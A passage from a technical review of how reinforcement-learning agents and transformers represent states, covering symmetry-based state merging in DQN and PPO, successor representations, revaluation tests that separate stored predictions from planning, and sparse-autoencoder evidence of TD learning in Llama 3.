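T′(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ T(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with f(s″) = f(s′), and

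R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a),

where T′ and R′ are the transition probabilities and rewards of the smaller process. States that share a merged state must therefore have the same chance of moving into each merged state, once their actions have been matched up. Ravindran and Barto prove that equivalent states have equal optimal values and that an optimal policy for the small process translates into one for the original. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) adds that the values stay equal under any policy translated in this way, even a bad one.

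Bisimulation, an older notion of equivalence, requires the same action to have the same effect in both states. It cannot merge the two cells of the grid, because going up leads to the reward from one cell and into a wall from the other.

### Two networks in a labyrinth

*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang et al., 2021) studied how mice learn to navigate a labyrinth, and the main experiment uses a copy of that labyrinth. The agent sees the maze from above and must choose correctly between two branches six times to reach the goal. Many branches are mirror images, so the maze has many equivalent states.

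Both networks have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units. They differ only in their heads. DQN has one output per action, while PPO has a policy head and a value head on a shared encoder. Halvagal and colleagues trained both networks until they solved the maze consistently.

They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which describes a network by the pairs of states that it treats as alike. They recorded each layer's activations in every state, subtracted the average over states and computed the cosine similarity of each pair,

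h(s)·h(s′) / (‖h(s)‖ ‖h(s′)‖),

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

In DQN, states that are equivalent under the maze's symmetry became much more similar than the average pair, while states that only share a best action did not. PPO showed the reverse. DQN's pattern appeared in the two fully connected layers and was stronger deeper in the maze, where most states are. PPO's pattern appeared at most depths and continued into both the policy and value heads.

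Halvagal and colleagues attribute this to what each algorithm has to learn. Symmetric states have the same value, so learning values favors representing them alike, whereas learning a policy mainly requires identifying which action to take. PPO's value estimates were also less accurate than DQN's, which suggests that the policy loss dominated the training of the shared encoder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general risk when two heads share an encoder.

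The explanation does not establish whether DQN encodes the symmetry or just the value. The two largely coincide in this maze, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing pairs of states that are equally far from the goal but not symmetric would distinguish the two possibilities.

### How much the two groupings overlap

The comparison would be hard to interpret if symmetric states nearly always shared a best action. Halvagal and colleagues found that 2.4% of state pairs are symmetric and 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric. Symmetry therefore can't explain PPO's grouping, although it explains why DQN makes same-action pairs slightly more similar.

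These percentages mean that symmetric pairs share a best action about twice as often as other pairs. If PPO grouped states purely by action, symmetric pairs should show a little under half of the extra similarity that same-action pairs show, but their similarity was close to the average. PPO's features probably also depend on something else, such as the agent's position in the maze, though the paper does not discuss this.

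### SARSA(n), Cartpole, Pong and Atari transfer

DQN and PPO also differ in their training data. DQN learns from stored past experience, while PPO learns only from experience generated by its current policy. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA(n), which learns values like DQN but uses current experience like PPO. In a smaller maze with four choices, this network grouped symmetric states as DQN did, which suggests that the objective causes the grouping. However, to help SARSA(n) learn, they added a reward based on the distance to the goal. Symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so this reward may itself have encouraged the grouping.

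In both DQN and PPO, the representations of all pairs of states first became more similar during training. Later, only some pairs stayed similar, and which ones did depended on the algorithm. These patterns appeared before performance peaked, so an experimenter who probes only the finished agent could miss a stage when the network still represented symmetric states differently.

The other tasks gave weaker versions of the same result. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, both networks had similar activations for states with the same action, but only DQN had more similar activations for mirror-image states than for random pairs. In *Pong*, DQN's activations were slightly more similar for mirror-image screens, while PPO grouped screens by action only near its output. Neither task has a known exact reduction, so Halvagal and colleagues could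 test only the obvious mirror symmetry.

They also tested whether DQN's features transfer better between Atari games. They trained agents on one game for 10 million steps, replaced the head and continued on another game. These are the average scores over three runs, compared with agents that had no earlier training:

| Game | Earlier game | DQN without | DQN with | PPO without | PPO with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
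| *Breakout* | *Pong* | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| *Breakout* | *Space Invaders* | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| *Pong* | *Breakout* | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| *Pong* | *Space Invaders* | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| *Space Invaders* | *Breakout* | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| *Space Invaders* | *Pong* | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

DQN improved in five of six cases and PPO in one. But four of DQN's five gains are smaller than the standard deviation of its baseline, and its largest change is a drop. Halvagal and colleagues point out that this drop occurred from *Space Invaders* to *Pong*, where the axis of symmetry changes. However, the axis also changes from *Breakout* to *Pong*, where DQN's score rose. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. To test whether it is causal, they suggest training PPO with a loss function that makes its representations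 of symmetric states alike.

### What merging would do to the successor matrix

Halvagal and colleagues list successor representations among the things they did not explore, so the consequences for M are an inference that the paper does not make. A small example shows the problem. Take the chain from A to B to C and add a parallel corridor from A′ to B′ that ends in the same C. The agent moves right in every cell until it reaches C, where it stays. With γ = 0.5, M is:

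| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to A′ | Visits to B′ | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If C gives a reward of 1 at every step, A and A′ both have a value of 0.5. Each action also has the same value in A as in A′, so DQN could give the two states identical activations and still play perfectly. The best prediction any decoder could make for both would then be the average of their rows, (0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5). If B and B′ also had identical activations, the highest possible R² on the five states would be 0.52, even for a non-linear decoder.

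Grouping cells by action would lower R² even more here. The best action is "right" in all four corridor cells, and a layer that merged them would limit R² to 0.34. PPO's shared layers cannot merge all four if its value head is accurate, because A and B have different values.

A successor representation over the merged states could survive, though. Suppose the two A cells share one feature, the two B cells share another, and C has its own. The successor features MΦ are then (1, 0.5, 0.5) for both A and A′, and (0, 1, 1) for both B and B′. These are the rows of M for the original chain. A layer that has lost the full M can therefore still contain the complete successor representation of the reduced maze. An agent needs only this to compute value, because the reward is the same within each group.

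*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) uses this property to discover which states to merge. In one example, the agent receives a reward for entering the rightmost column of a 4×4 grid, so only the agent's column matters. Under a random policy, all four cells in a column have the same successor features over columns. The method starts with all states in one group, splits it wherever rewards differ, and then keeps splitting groups whose members have different successor features over the current groups. It could help an experimenter who doesn't know in advance which states in a maze are equivalent. However, it compares states under the same action, so it would not merge the two cells of the 2×2 grid.

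The merged rows are equal only if the agent behaves equivalently in equivalent states. If it stays put half the time in A′ but never in A, it spends more time in the A group when it starts from A′. The experimenter therefore has to compute the merged rows from the agent's actual policy.

### Similar activations are not identical

RSA cannot show that DQN has merged any states completely. Suppose two units have activations of (1, 0.1) in A and (1, −0.1) in A′. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.98, yet a probe with a weight of 5 on the second unit and a constant of 0.5 correctly predicts one visit to A from A and none from A′. A ridge penalty discourages such large weights, so a low probe score could be due to the penalty. Cosine similarity also ignores the lengths of vectors, so even a similarity of 1 would not prove that two vectors are identical.

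A competent agent cannot completely merge two symmetric states that require different actions. In the 2×2 grid, the agent has to go up from one of the symmetric cells and right from the other. The head computes its outputs from the last hidden layer, so identical activations there would give the same action in both cells. In the labyrinth, 38% of symmetric pairs do not share a best action. The activations for the two states in each of these pairs must differ at least enough for the head to produce different actions, and a probe could use the same difference.

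*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to compute one simple and one complicated feature of its input. The network computed both perfectly on new data, but the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the complicated one only about 5%. Under RSA, this network looked much like one trained on the simple feature alone. DQN could likewise keep information about M in a small part of its activity while value dominates the similarities RSA measures.

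The similarities can also change without any change in what a linear readout can recover. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four units that encode a direction on a circle. Rotating the units' preferred directions together changes the similarity between the representations of two perpendicular directions from 0 to as much as 0.5, but a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly either way. Differences between DQN and PPO are therefore more convincing if they recur across many training runs.

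### What a regression study should vary

Regressing M on the hidden states, with the controls for position and value, would directly test whether M can be decoded. The study should include at least one value learner and one policy learner, because failing to decode M from DQN would be little evidence that it can't be decoded from PPO.

For PPO, it also matters whether the actor, which chooses actions, shares an encoder with the critic, which estimates value. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how much information activations carry about which states follow one another. A separate critic's activations carried 324% more of this information than a shared encoder's, and a separate actor's carried 96% less. The critic is therefore the more promising place to look for M, although recognising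 consecutive states does not require a discounted sum over the future.

The experimenter should also probe every layer. The picture of the maze shows where the agent is, so early layers may retain enough to reconstruct M even if later layers merge symmetric states. A score that falls from layer to layer would fit this explanation, especially if the score for the merged states stayed high.

Comparing whole networks can't replace decoding M from each one, because two networks can look similar on average and still differ on M. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that several common similarity measures amount to an average over many possible decoding targets. It also gives a version for a single chosen target, which an experimenter could apply to each column of M.

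Finally, the study should define M over all states and, separately, over the merged ones. The probe's errors on held-out states would then help distinguish merging from a failure to learn M. If the layer has merged A and A′, a probe trained on A but not A′ will predict A's row for A′, giving the right time until the goal but the wrong corridor. A probe that had failed to learn M would not be expected to make that particular mistake.

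## Telling a stored prediction from planning

If a regression study finds M in an agent's hidden states and the result holds under every control, the agent predicts where its policy will take it, but it may not plan. Planning means working out, at the moment of choice, what would follow from the available actions, whereas M contains predictions the agent has already learned. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent with an SR can choose an action without explicit planning or rollouts (simulated runs through the environment).

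Carvalho and colleagues distinguish predictive models from predictive representations. Given enough time, an agent can run a predictive model forward to answer almost any question about the future. A predictive representation stores the answers to certain questions in advance, so the agent can use them quickly but can't look up answers to other questions. M is a predictive representation because it combines the one-step transitions into long-run totals.

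These totals leave out details that a plan would need. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a row of M contains 0.25 for a state that the agent visits at most once. The agent may be certain to reach that state in two steps, or it may have an even chance of reaching it in the next step. M as a whole determines P, but the agent would have to invert M to find it. Even then, P describes only what happens under the agent's policy, not what would follow from actions that the policy never takes.

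### The revaluation test on the chain

In a revaluation test, the experimenter changes the rewards or transitions after the agent has learned a task. The agent experiences only the part that changed, and the experimenter then checks whether the agent's value estimate for an earlier state has changed too.

In the chain from A to B to C with γ = 0.5, C gives a reward of 1 at every step and A has a value of 0.5. Suppose the reward in C rises to 3, and the agent discovers this by starting in C. An agent that stores M and r separately changes one entry in r. A's row of M is still (1, 0.5, 0.5), so A's value becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is correct. An agent that learns only values corrects the value of C from 2 to 6, but its value for A stays at 0.5 until further walks along the chain update it.

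Now suppose the reward in C is 1 again, but B leads to a new absorbing state D, which has no reward. The agent starts in B and experiences only the step to D. TD learning updates only the row of the state the agent has just left, as *Reward Bases* describes. With repetition, B's row becomes (0, 1, 0, 1) for A, B, C and D, and its value falls to 0. A's row still contains 0.5 visits to C and none to D, so the agent still gives A a value of 0.5, although the correct value is 0. A planner that knows A leads to B and has learned B leads to D computes the correct value.

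M can also fail when only a reward changes. Suppose B has two exits, one to C and one to D, and the agent has learned to take the exit to C. D then starts giving a reward of 3. Starting from B, the agent learns to go to D instead, so A should now be worth 1.5. But A's row still describes the old policy, which never visits D, so the value of A stays at 0.5. The next table gives the value of A for each kind of agent after each change.

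| Agent | Reward in C rises to 3 | B leads to D | D becomes the better exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores values only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stores M and r | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plans with a one-step model | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Correct value | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that researchers have traditionally taken success after either a reward change or a transition change as a sign of model-based learning. This inference is unsafe for reward changes because, as Russek and colleagues argued in 2017, choices that look model-based may come from TD learning on top of an SR. Kulkarni and colleagues' maze test of DSR, which tripled the reward at the goal, belongs in the first column, where M and planning give the same answer.

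### How people respond to the two changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people both versions of the test. In the first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. They then watched the sequences again, starting from the second picture. In eight games the final rewards were swapped, in another eight the second pictures led to each other's final pictures, and in four nothing changed. Participants then rated which of the two first pictures would lead to more reward, without having seen either of them since the change.

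Both changes altered the values of the first pictures equally, so a planner should do equally well on both. An agent that relies only on a stored M should change its rating after a reward change but not after a transition change. The participants' ratings fit neither prediction, because they shifted more after reward changes than after transition changes (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), but transition changes still had a clear effect compared with no change (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). The participants also took longer to answer after transition changes.

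Participants in the second experiment chose their way through the rooms of a castle instead of watching. Their first choice led to one of two rooms, and their second led to a room with a reward. Momennejad and colleagues recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the task. The remaining 88 never entered the first room during the relearning phase, and then made a single choice there.

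This experiment added the third change from the table, a new reward that alters the best second choice. People did about as badly after this change as after a transition change (p = 0.58 for the difference). If they simply learned new transitions less well than new rewards, they should have had little trouble with it, because only a reward is new. The regression estimates imply that the odds of switching to the other first choice after an ordinary reward change were about 2.2 times the odds after a transition change, and 1.9 times the odds after the change in the best second choice.

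A model that averaged the ratings of a planner and an SR learner fitted the results of the first experiment. It had one more free parameter than either model alone, but neither could produce the pattern with any parameter values. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people use something like an SR. They are weaker evidence that people also plan, because people could partly succeed after a transition change in other ways.

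An agent can replay old experience between the change and the choice. If the agent on the chain has learned that B leads to D and then recalls a step from A to B, the TD target for A's row is (1, 0, 0, 0) plus half of B's new row, or (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Once A's row reaches this target, A has the correct value of 0, and the agent can choose without simulating anything. Replay also corrects the value of A in an agent that stores only values, because its target for A is half of B's new value, which is 0. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* used brain imaging during a similar task with reward changes and found that signs of replay while people were off task predicted how well they later adapted.

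An SR learner can partly succeed without replay. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) simulated the human experiment with a learner that tracks its uncertainty about M. Such a learner can also track which of its errors are likely to occur together, so new evidence about B's row can correct A's row too. The failure in the table is therefore specific to a stored M learned by ordinary TD. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* says that people are often assumed to learn an SR this way, but that how they acquire it remains unknown.

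### From wrong predictions to wrong choices

In the behavioural experiments, researchers infer a stored prediction from people's errors. In the preprint *Neural evidence for the successor representation in choice evaluation*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2021) looked for the prediction itself in brain activity. They scanned participants during a choice task in which an SR would cause particular mistakes about which states lie several steps ahead. While the participants evaluated their options, the researchers decoded predictions of upcoming states from activity in the sensory cortex. When people made the errors that an SR would cause, the decoded activity reflected the corresponding wrong predictions.

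On the chain, this would mean that a person at A still expects to reach C after B has started to lead to D, and chooses accordingly. Decoding could show that people think about future states without showing that they use those predictions to choose, and a wrong choice could come from carelessness. Finding the same mistake in the decoded prediction and the choice is better evidence that the prediction supports the choice, though it is still a correlation. A planner with an outdated one-step model would also predict C, so an experimenter has to check that the person knows where B now leads.

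To run the equivalent experiment on a deep agent, an experimenter would fit a probe for M before the change, let the agent experience the step from B to D, and then decode A's row. If the row still predicts visits to C and the agent still heads for C, a stored prediction is a plausible cause. The experimenter could then edit the row and see whether the agent's choice changes. Nobody can make such an edit with comparable precision in a person.

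### Four combinations of SR and planning

Finding an SR and finding planning are separate results, and a plausible mechanism exists for each combination.

| | The agent plans | The agent does not plan |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds an SR | A one-step model produces a row of M at each decision | The agent stores M and multiplies it by r |
| Probe finds no SR | The agent simulates one path at a time | The agent stores only values or action preferences |

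The top left case is the easiest to misread, because the agent may recompute the SR from a one-step model instead of storing it, as one version of Vértes and Sahani's network does. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* (Fang, Aronov and colleagues, 2022) shows that the activity of a recurrent network computes the SR when its connection weights match the one-step transition probabilities.

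On the chain, the unit for A receives a constant input, and each unit passes half of its activity to the unit for the next state. The activity starts at (1, 0, 0), goes through (1, 0.5, 0), (1, 0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0.5, 0.375), and eventually settles at A's row, (1, 0.5, 0.5). A probe applied after the activity has settled would find the SR. But if B starts leading to D, the network only has to change the connections from B to settle at (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) the next time it starts in A, so the network passes the test that a stored M fails.

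One such run predicts what will happen under a single policy. To plan fully, the agent would have to repeat the computation for different actions and compare the results. An experimenter can at least tell the computed row from a stored one by probing every internal step, because the entry for C rises gradually in the recurrent network, whereas a stored row should appear all at once.

An agent can also combine a short search with a stored M. If it simulates one step from A and then uses B's row to value what follows, it passes the transition test because B's row is up to date. But if another state Z comes before A, the agent in Z looks ahead only to A, whose row is wrong, and values Z at 0.25 instead of 0. Varying the distance between the change and the choice would therefore show how far the agent looks ahead.

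In the bottom left case, the planner's weights contain a one-step model, but it simulates B and then C, keeping only a running total of the reward. Its activity never has to contain the discounted visits to all states at once. Go programs that use tree search explore individual lines of play in this way, starting from the current position. When the search ends, a probe might find the chosen action and its value but no other information about M. The planner may also have considered actions that its policy hardly ever takes, and M for that policy contains little information about where those actions lead.

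The two cases without planning are simpler. Even an agent that stores only values or action preferences can behave perfectly in a maze that never changes. The regression test is also limited, because a probe can appear to decode a successor representation when the hidden state actually encodes position. This mistake is possible whether or not the agent plans, since a planner also has to track its position.

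Distinguishing between these mechanisms requires evidence about what the network computes. Such evidence suggests that some maze-trained Transformers do not plan paths, but that a recurrent agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban does plan.

### Revaluation in deep agents

The predictions for the chain assume that experience in B does not change A's entries, which is true of a table. In a deep network, the same weights produce the outputs for every state, so a training step on the move from B to D can change the output for A without any planning. DQN also replays stored transitions, which can carry the change back to A. The experimenter can avoid this second problem by removing old transitions from the replay buffer.

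The change must also be invisible from A. If the agent sees an image of the whole maze, a new wall changes its input at A, and an ordinary feedforward network may have learned to respond correctly to such images.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) applied the logic of the human and animal experiments to reinforcement learning algorithms. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes the test, which has two end states, T1 and T2. The agent first learns to head for T1. The rewards then change so that T2 is better, but the agent sees only the area around T1. The experimenter then measures how often the agent reaches T2 from elsewhere, compared with an optimal agent. A regret of 0 means the agent chose correctly from the start of this last phase.

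This test resembles the third column of the table because the best route changes. An agent whose only M was learned while heading for T1 would have little information about how to reach T2. But an agent that also stored successor features for a policy leading to T2 could switch to it immediately through generalised policy improvement, without a one-step model. This is a reason to doubt *The LoCA Regret*'s claim that the measure can uniquely identify model-based behaviour. The 2022 paper more cautiously says that the regret shows whether a method adapts but little else about model-based learning, because other techniques can also reduce the need for retraining. It also says that the score depends considerably on choices such as the agent's starting position, and that even an adaptive method may not reach a regret of 0 in a random environment.

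Recurrent agents trained on many variants of a task avoid the problem of shared weights, because the experimenter can freeze the weights and let the agent adapt through its memory. Researchers have tested such agents on the two-step task, which neuroscientists developed to separate model-free from model-based choice. Suppose the left button leads to room X 80% of the time and to room Y otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. The chance of a reward in each room changes over time. If the agent presses left, lands in Y and receives a reward, a simple model-free learner presses left again, whereas a planner presses right because that button usually leads to Y.

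*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used A2C, a model-free method, to train a recurrent agent on a version of the task that gave model-based choice a greater advantage. The agent's choices showed the pattern that neuroscientists conventionally read as model-based. *Been There, Done That* (2018) added visual cues to the task that let agents with a long-term memory recall what had happened in a similar earlier episode. It then fitted a model to the agents' choices to identify their strategies, and found the same pattern of learning that an earlier study had found in people.

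The pattern does not show that the agent plans. Momennejad and colleagues point out that an agent using an SR would produce it too, because only the rewards change in the two-step task. If the SR stores a 20% chance of reaching Y after left and an 80% chance after right, a rise of 0.5 in Y's estimated reward raises the value of left by 0.1 and of right by 0.4, before discounting. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an even simpler alternative, in which an agent facing fixed transitions learns a habit such as "after a reward in Y, press right" and makes choices much like a planner's. Its version of the task therefore switches the transitions as well as the rewards.

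Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, compared such explanations. They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted four families of models to the networks' action probabilities: model-free, reward-as-cue (the habit just described), model-based and latent-state. A latent-state agent infers which room is currently the good one and presses the button it has learned for that case. Model-based and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. With more training, the networks became more like the latent-state model.

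The two strategies differ because a latent-state agent treats the rooms as linked. If exactly one room is good at a time, a missing reward in X is evidence that Y is good. A typical model-based learner lowers its estimate for X but doesn't change its estimate for Y. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) also supports the latent-state explanation, concluding that the activity of recurrent meta-RL agents acts as a belief about the task's hidden state and that this helps explain their seemingly model-based behaviour.

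Li and Mattar also examined the hidden states. Activity clustered by room and reward, and within each cluster it lay along a curve, with position on the curve roughly matching the network's action probabilities. This would make it easy to mistake action probabilities for an SR. If p is the probability of pressing left, the expected discounted number of visits to X on that trial is γ(0.2 + 0.6p). A probe that can decode p can therefore produce this entry of M, even if the network has never predicted which room comes next. Switching the transitions would expose the mistake, because the correct entry would become γ(0.8 − 0.6p), but a probe fitted to p before the switch would still output γ(0.2 + 0.6p).

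## Transformers that learn a maze or graph from their context

The recurrent agents in the two-step task adapt through their memory while their weights stay frozen. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also adapt with frozen weights. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as words or records of single moves, and computes a vector of activations for each one. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens' vectors to each token's vector. The sequence so far is the model's context, and learning from it without changing the weights is called in-context learning. An experimenter can therefore follow how a network's map of an environment develops within a single sequence.

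### Solving new mazes from records of exploration

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, trained a three-layer transformer on many mazes and tested it on new ones. The context records moves that an agent made while exploring the maze. The model then receives a query state and must output the best action there. Training is supervised, with a loss that compares the model's answer with the correct action. Unlike the predictive losses of Fang and Stachenfeld, this loss does not train the model to predict what comes next.

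Some of the mazes are 5×5 grids, and others are seven-layer trees that branch like the labyrinth Rosenberg and colleagues built for mice. A full binary tree of this depth has 127 positions, and the deepest are six moves from the root.

To see whether the activations reflected the layout of a maze, Fang and Rajan used kernel alignment. This method starts with a table K that gives the similarity of the activations for every pair of states, and compares it with a target table L:

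alignment = Σ K(s, s′) L(s, s′) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs. If the two tables are proportional, the alignment is 1. The level can be misleading on its own. For a corridor of three cells and the target 0.8^distance, a network with identical activations in every cell would reach 0.99 unless the experimenter first subtracted the averages. A change in alignment over time is usually more informative.

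Fang and Rajan chose γ^d as the target, where d is the number of actions between two states. They picked the γ that gave the highest alignment, which was 0.8 in the grid and 0.6 in the tree. The alignment rose as the model received more experience in its context, so its activations took on the layout of the maze. In the grid, the reward made little difference to this. They also found that the model aligned its representations across environments with different sensory inputs.

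### How close the target is to M

In a long corridor, Fang and Rajan's target has the same form as the successor matrix. If an agent steps left or right at random, its expected discounted visits to a cell d steps away are

M(s, s′) = ρ^d / √(1 − γ²), where ρ = (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ.

With γ = 0.9, ρ is 0.63, so a target of 0.63^d is proportional to M and no alignment score could distinguish the two. The γ in the target also differs from the discount factor of the matching SR. A target of 0.8^d corresponds to an SR with γ = 0.98, and 0.6^d to one with γ = 0.88.

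The two differ more in a grid. The next table compares them for an agent that starts in the centre of an open 5×5 grid and moves at random, staying put when it hits a wall. M again uses γ = 0.9.

| Cell | Actions away | Target, 0.8^d | Visits according to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 1 | 1.54 |
| Next to the centre | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Two cells away in a straight line | 2 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
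| Corner | 4 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The random walk reaches the diagonal neighbour more often because two short routes lead there, but the target depends only on distance. Still, the walk's visit frequency and the target both fall steadily from the centre to the corners, so activations that match one will resemble the other.

The M of an agent that follows the model's advice is very different from the target. If the goal is on the right edge, an agent in the centre always visits the cell to its right (0.9 discounted visits) and never visits the cell to its left, whereas the target is 0.8 for both cells. High alignment with the target is therefore evidence that the model represents distances within the maze, but not that it predicts where its own policy leads.

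Fang and Rajan use ridge probes to test for value and other quantities, but they never use M as a regression target in the main text or the appendices.

### Signs of value and of planning

If the model stored values, a probe should recover the optimal value V*, which depends on the number of moves to the reward. In the grid, the decoded value fitted a value based on straight-line distance better than it fitted V*. For example, a cell four columns from the goal and a cell two columns and two rows from it are both four moves away. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, discounting by the number of moves gives both cells a value of 0.66. Discounting by their straight-line distances, 4 and 2.8, gives 0.66 and 0.74. A probe can produce values based on straight-line distance from a network that encodes the positions of the goal and the query state, even if the network has never computed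 a value.

Straight-line distance doesn't help in a tree maze, because two neighbouring branches may connect only through the root. In these mazes, the probe recovered value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, and its r² never exceeded 0.53. The model has to choose actions much farther from the reward, so it is unlikely to rely on this value signal throughout the maze.

The depth of the network offers one possible reason for the short range. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a construction by Wang and colleagues in which each layer of a transformer carries out one round of TD learning on the moves in its context:

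w ← w + Σ (R + γ w·φ′ − w·φ) φ.

Here φ and φ′ are the features of a state and its successor, R is the reward, and the sum runs over all recorded moves. If every state has its own feature and w starts at zero, the first layer gives a value only to states one move from the reward. Each further layer adds states one move further away, so three layers reach states up to three moves from the reward. This matches the range in the tree, but it doesn't show that Fang and Rajan's model runs TD learning, because other ways of passing information from state to state would have the same limit.

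Fang and Rajan found no evidence that the model plans a path when the query arrives. A model that followed the route one move at a time would need the recorded moves through the intermediate states between the query state and the goal. Neither attribution, which estimates how much each context token contributes to the output, nor blocking attention to selected tokens showed that the model used those states at decision time.

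### Angles and tagged memories

For the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the model computes the angle from the query state to the goal. If the goal is three cells to the right and one cell up, it lies about 18° above the horizontal, and the closest action is "right". In a grid without inner walls, that move is always part of a shortest route. This computation requires a map in which directions are meaningful, but not expected visits, a value for each state or a simulated path. The same map will score well on kernel alignment with γ^d.

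For the tree, they propose that the model tags tokens in its memory. While processing the context, it computes something about the recorded moves and stores the result in those tokens' activations, which the query later reads.

Tags would suffice in a tree because the best action is to go back towards the root, except at junctions on the path from the root to the reward. If the reward is reached from the root by going left and then right, the model needs to remember only "left" at the root and "right" at the next junction. Even for a reward in the deepest layer, only six of the 127 positions need a tag.

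Tags, like position codes, could produce a false positive when probing for M. The tags, the query state and the layout together determine the agent's route, so a sufficiently flexible probe could reconstruct M for the best policy from a network that stored only which way to turn at a few junctions. Testing the probe on held-out goals would not remove the problem, because the tags change correctly when the reward moves.

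Fang and Rajan conclude that standard model-free and model-based methods don't describe the model well. Results that the model stores and later retrieves at the query also fall between the stored predictions and the planning at decision time that a revaluation test tries to separate. If a new move appears in the context after the model has tagged the old ones, a transformer whose tokens read only from earlier tokens cannot change those tags, but it can compute new ones in later tokens. An experimenter could add the same changed connection early in the context in one condition and just before the query in another. If performance dropped only for the late change, that would suggest that the model relies on tags it had already computed.

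### Sparse autoencoders in a language model

Fang and Rajan trained their transformer on mazes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for TD quantities and an SR in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict the next token in text, not as an agent on their tasks.

Each token in this model has a vector of 8,192 numbers, which the model's 80 blocks update in turn. Single numbers in such a vector often respond to several unrelated things. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite the vector as a combination of a few features. From a vector h, the encoder computes a list of features z, sets negative ones to zero, and passes the list to a decoder that produces a reconstruction h̃. Training minimises

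‖h − h̃‖² + β‖z‖₁²,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features and β = 0.00001. The penalty pushes most features to zero. Unlike with a probe, the researchers don't choose a quantity in advance. They compare the features with quantities such as the TD error only afterwards.

In one task, Llama chose left or right twice per episode and then received a reward. Every choice had a fixed result, unlike in the usual two-step task. Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Setting this feature to zero made Llama perform worse. Removing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning.

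In another task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5×5 grid. Removing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error clearly reduced its accuracy, while removing control features made little difference. This is evidence that the features affect Llama's behaviour, but the TD errors concern reward, not the successor representation M.

### A graph without rewards

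The graph task is closer to the SR. Demircan and colleagues assigned random words to the 15 nodes of a graph with three communities of five nodes. Each node has four neighbours, and two bottleneck nodes in each community connect it to the others. Llama read a random walk of 401 words and predicted the next word at each step. The task had no rewards or decisions, so the relevant policy is the random walk that generated the text.

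The next word is always one of four equally likely neighbours, so the best possible accuracy is 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. From about block 20 onwards, a linear classifier could also separate bottlenecks from other nodes, although predicting the next word doesn't require this distinction.

Demircan and colleagues then compared the SAE features with two learners that read the same sequence. One learned the SR by TD learning with γ = 0.99, and the other counted transitions to estimate P. For each state, they took the feature that correlated best with that state's column, and then averaged the results. These are the highest correlations they report:

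| Quantity | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SR | 0.62 |
| Transition matrix | 0.49 |
| TD error of the SR learner | 0.60 |
| Surprise at the next word, from the transition matrix | 0.18 |

A version of kernel alignment that subtracts the averages gave the same ranking, and so did the main analyses on the language models Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

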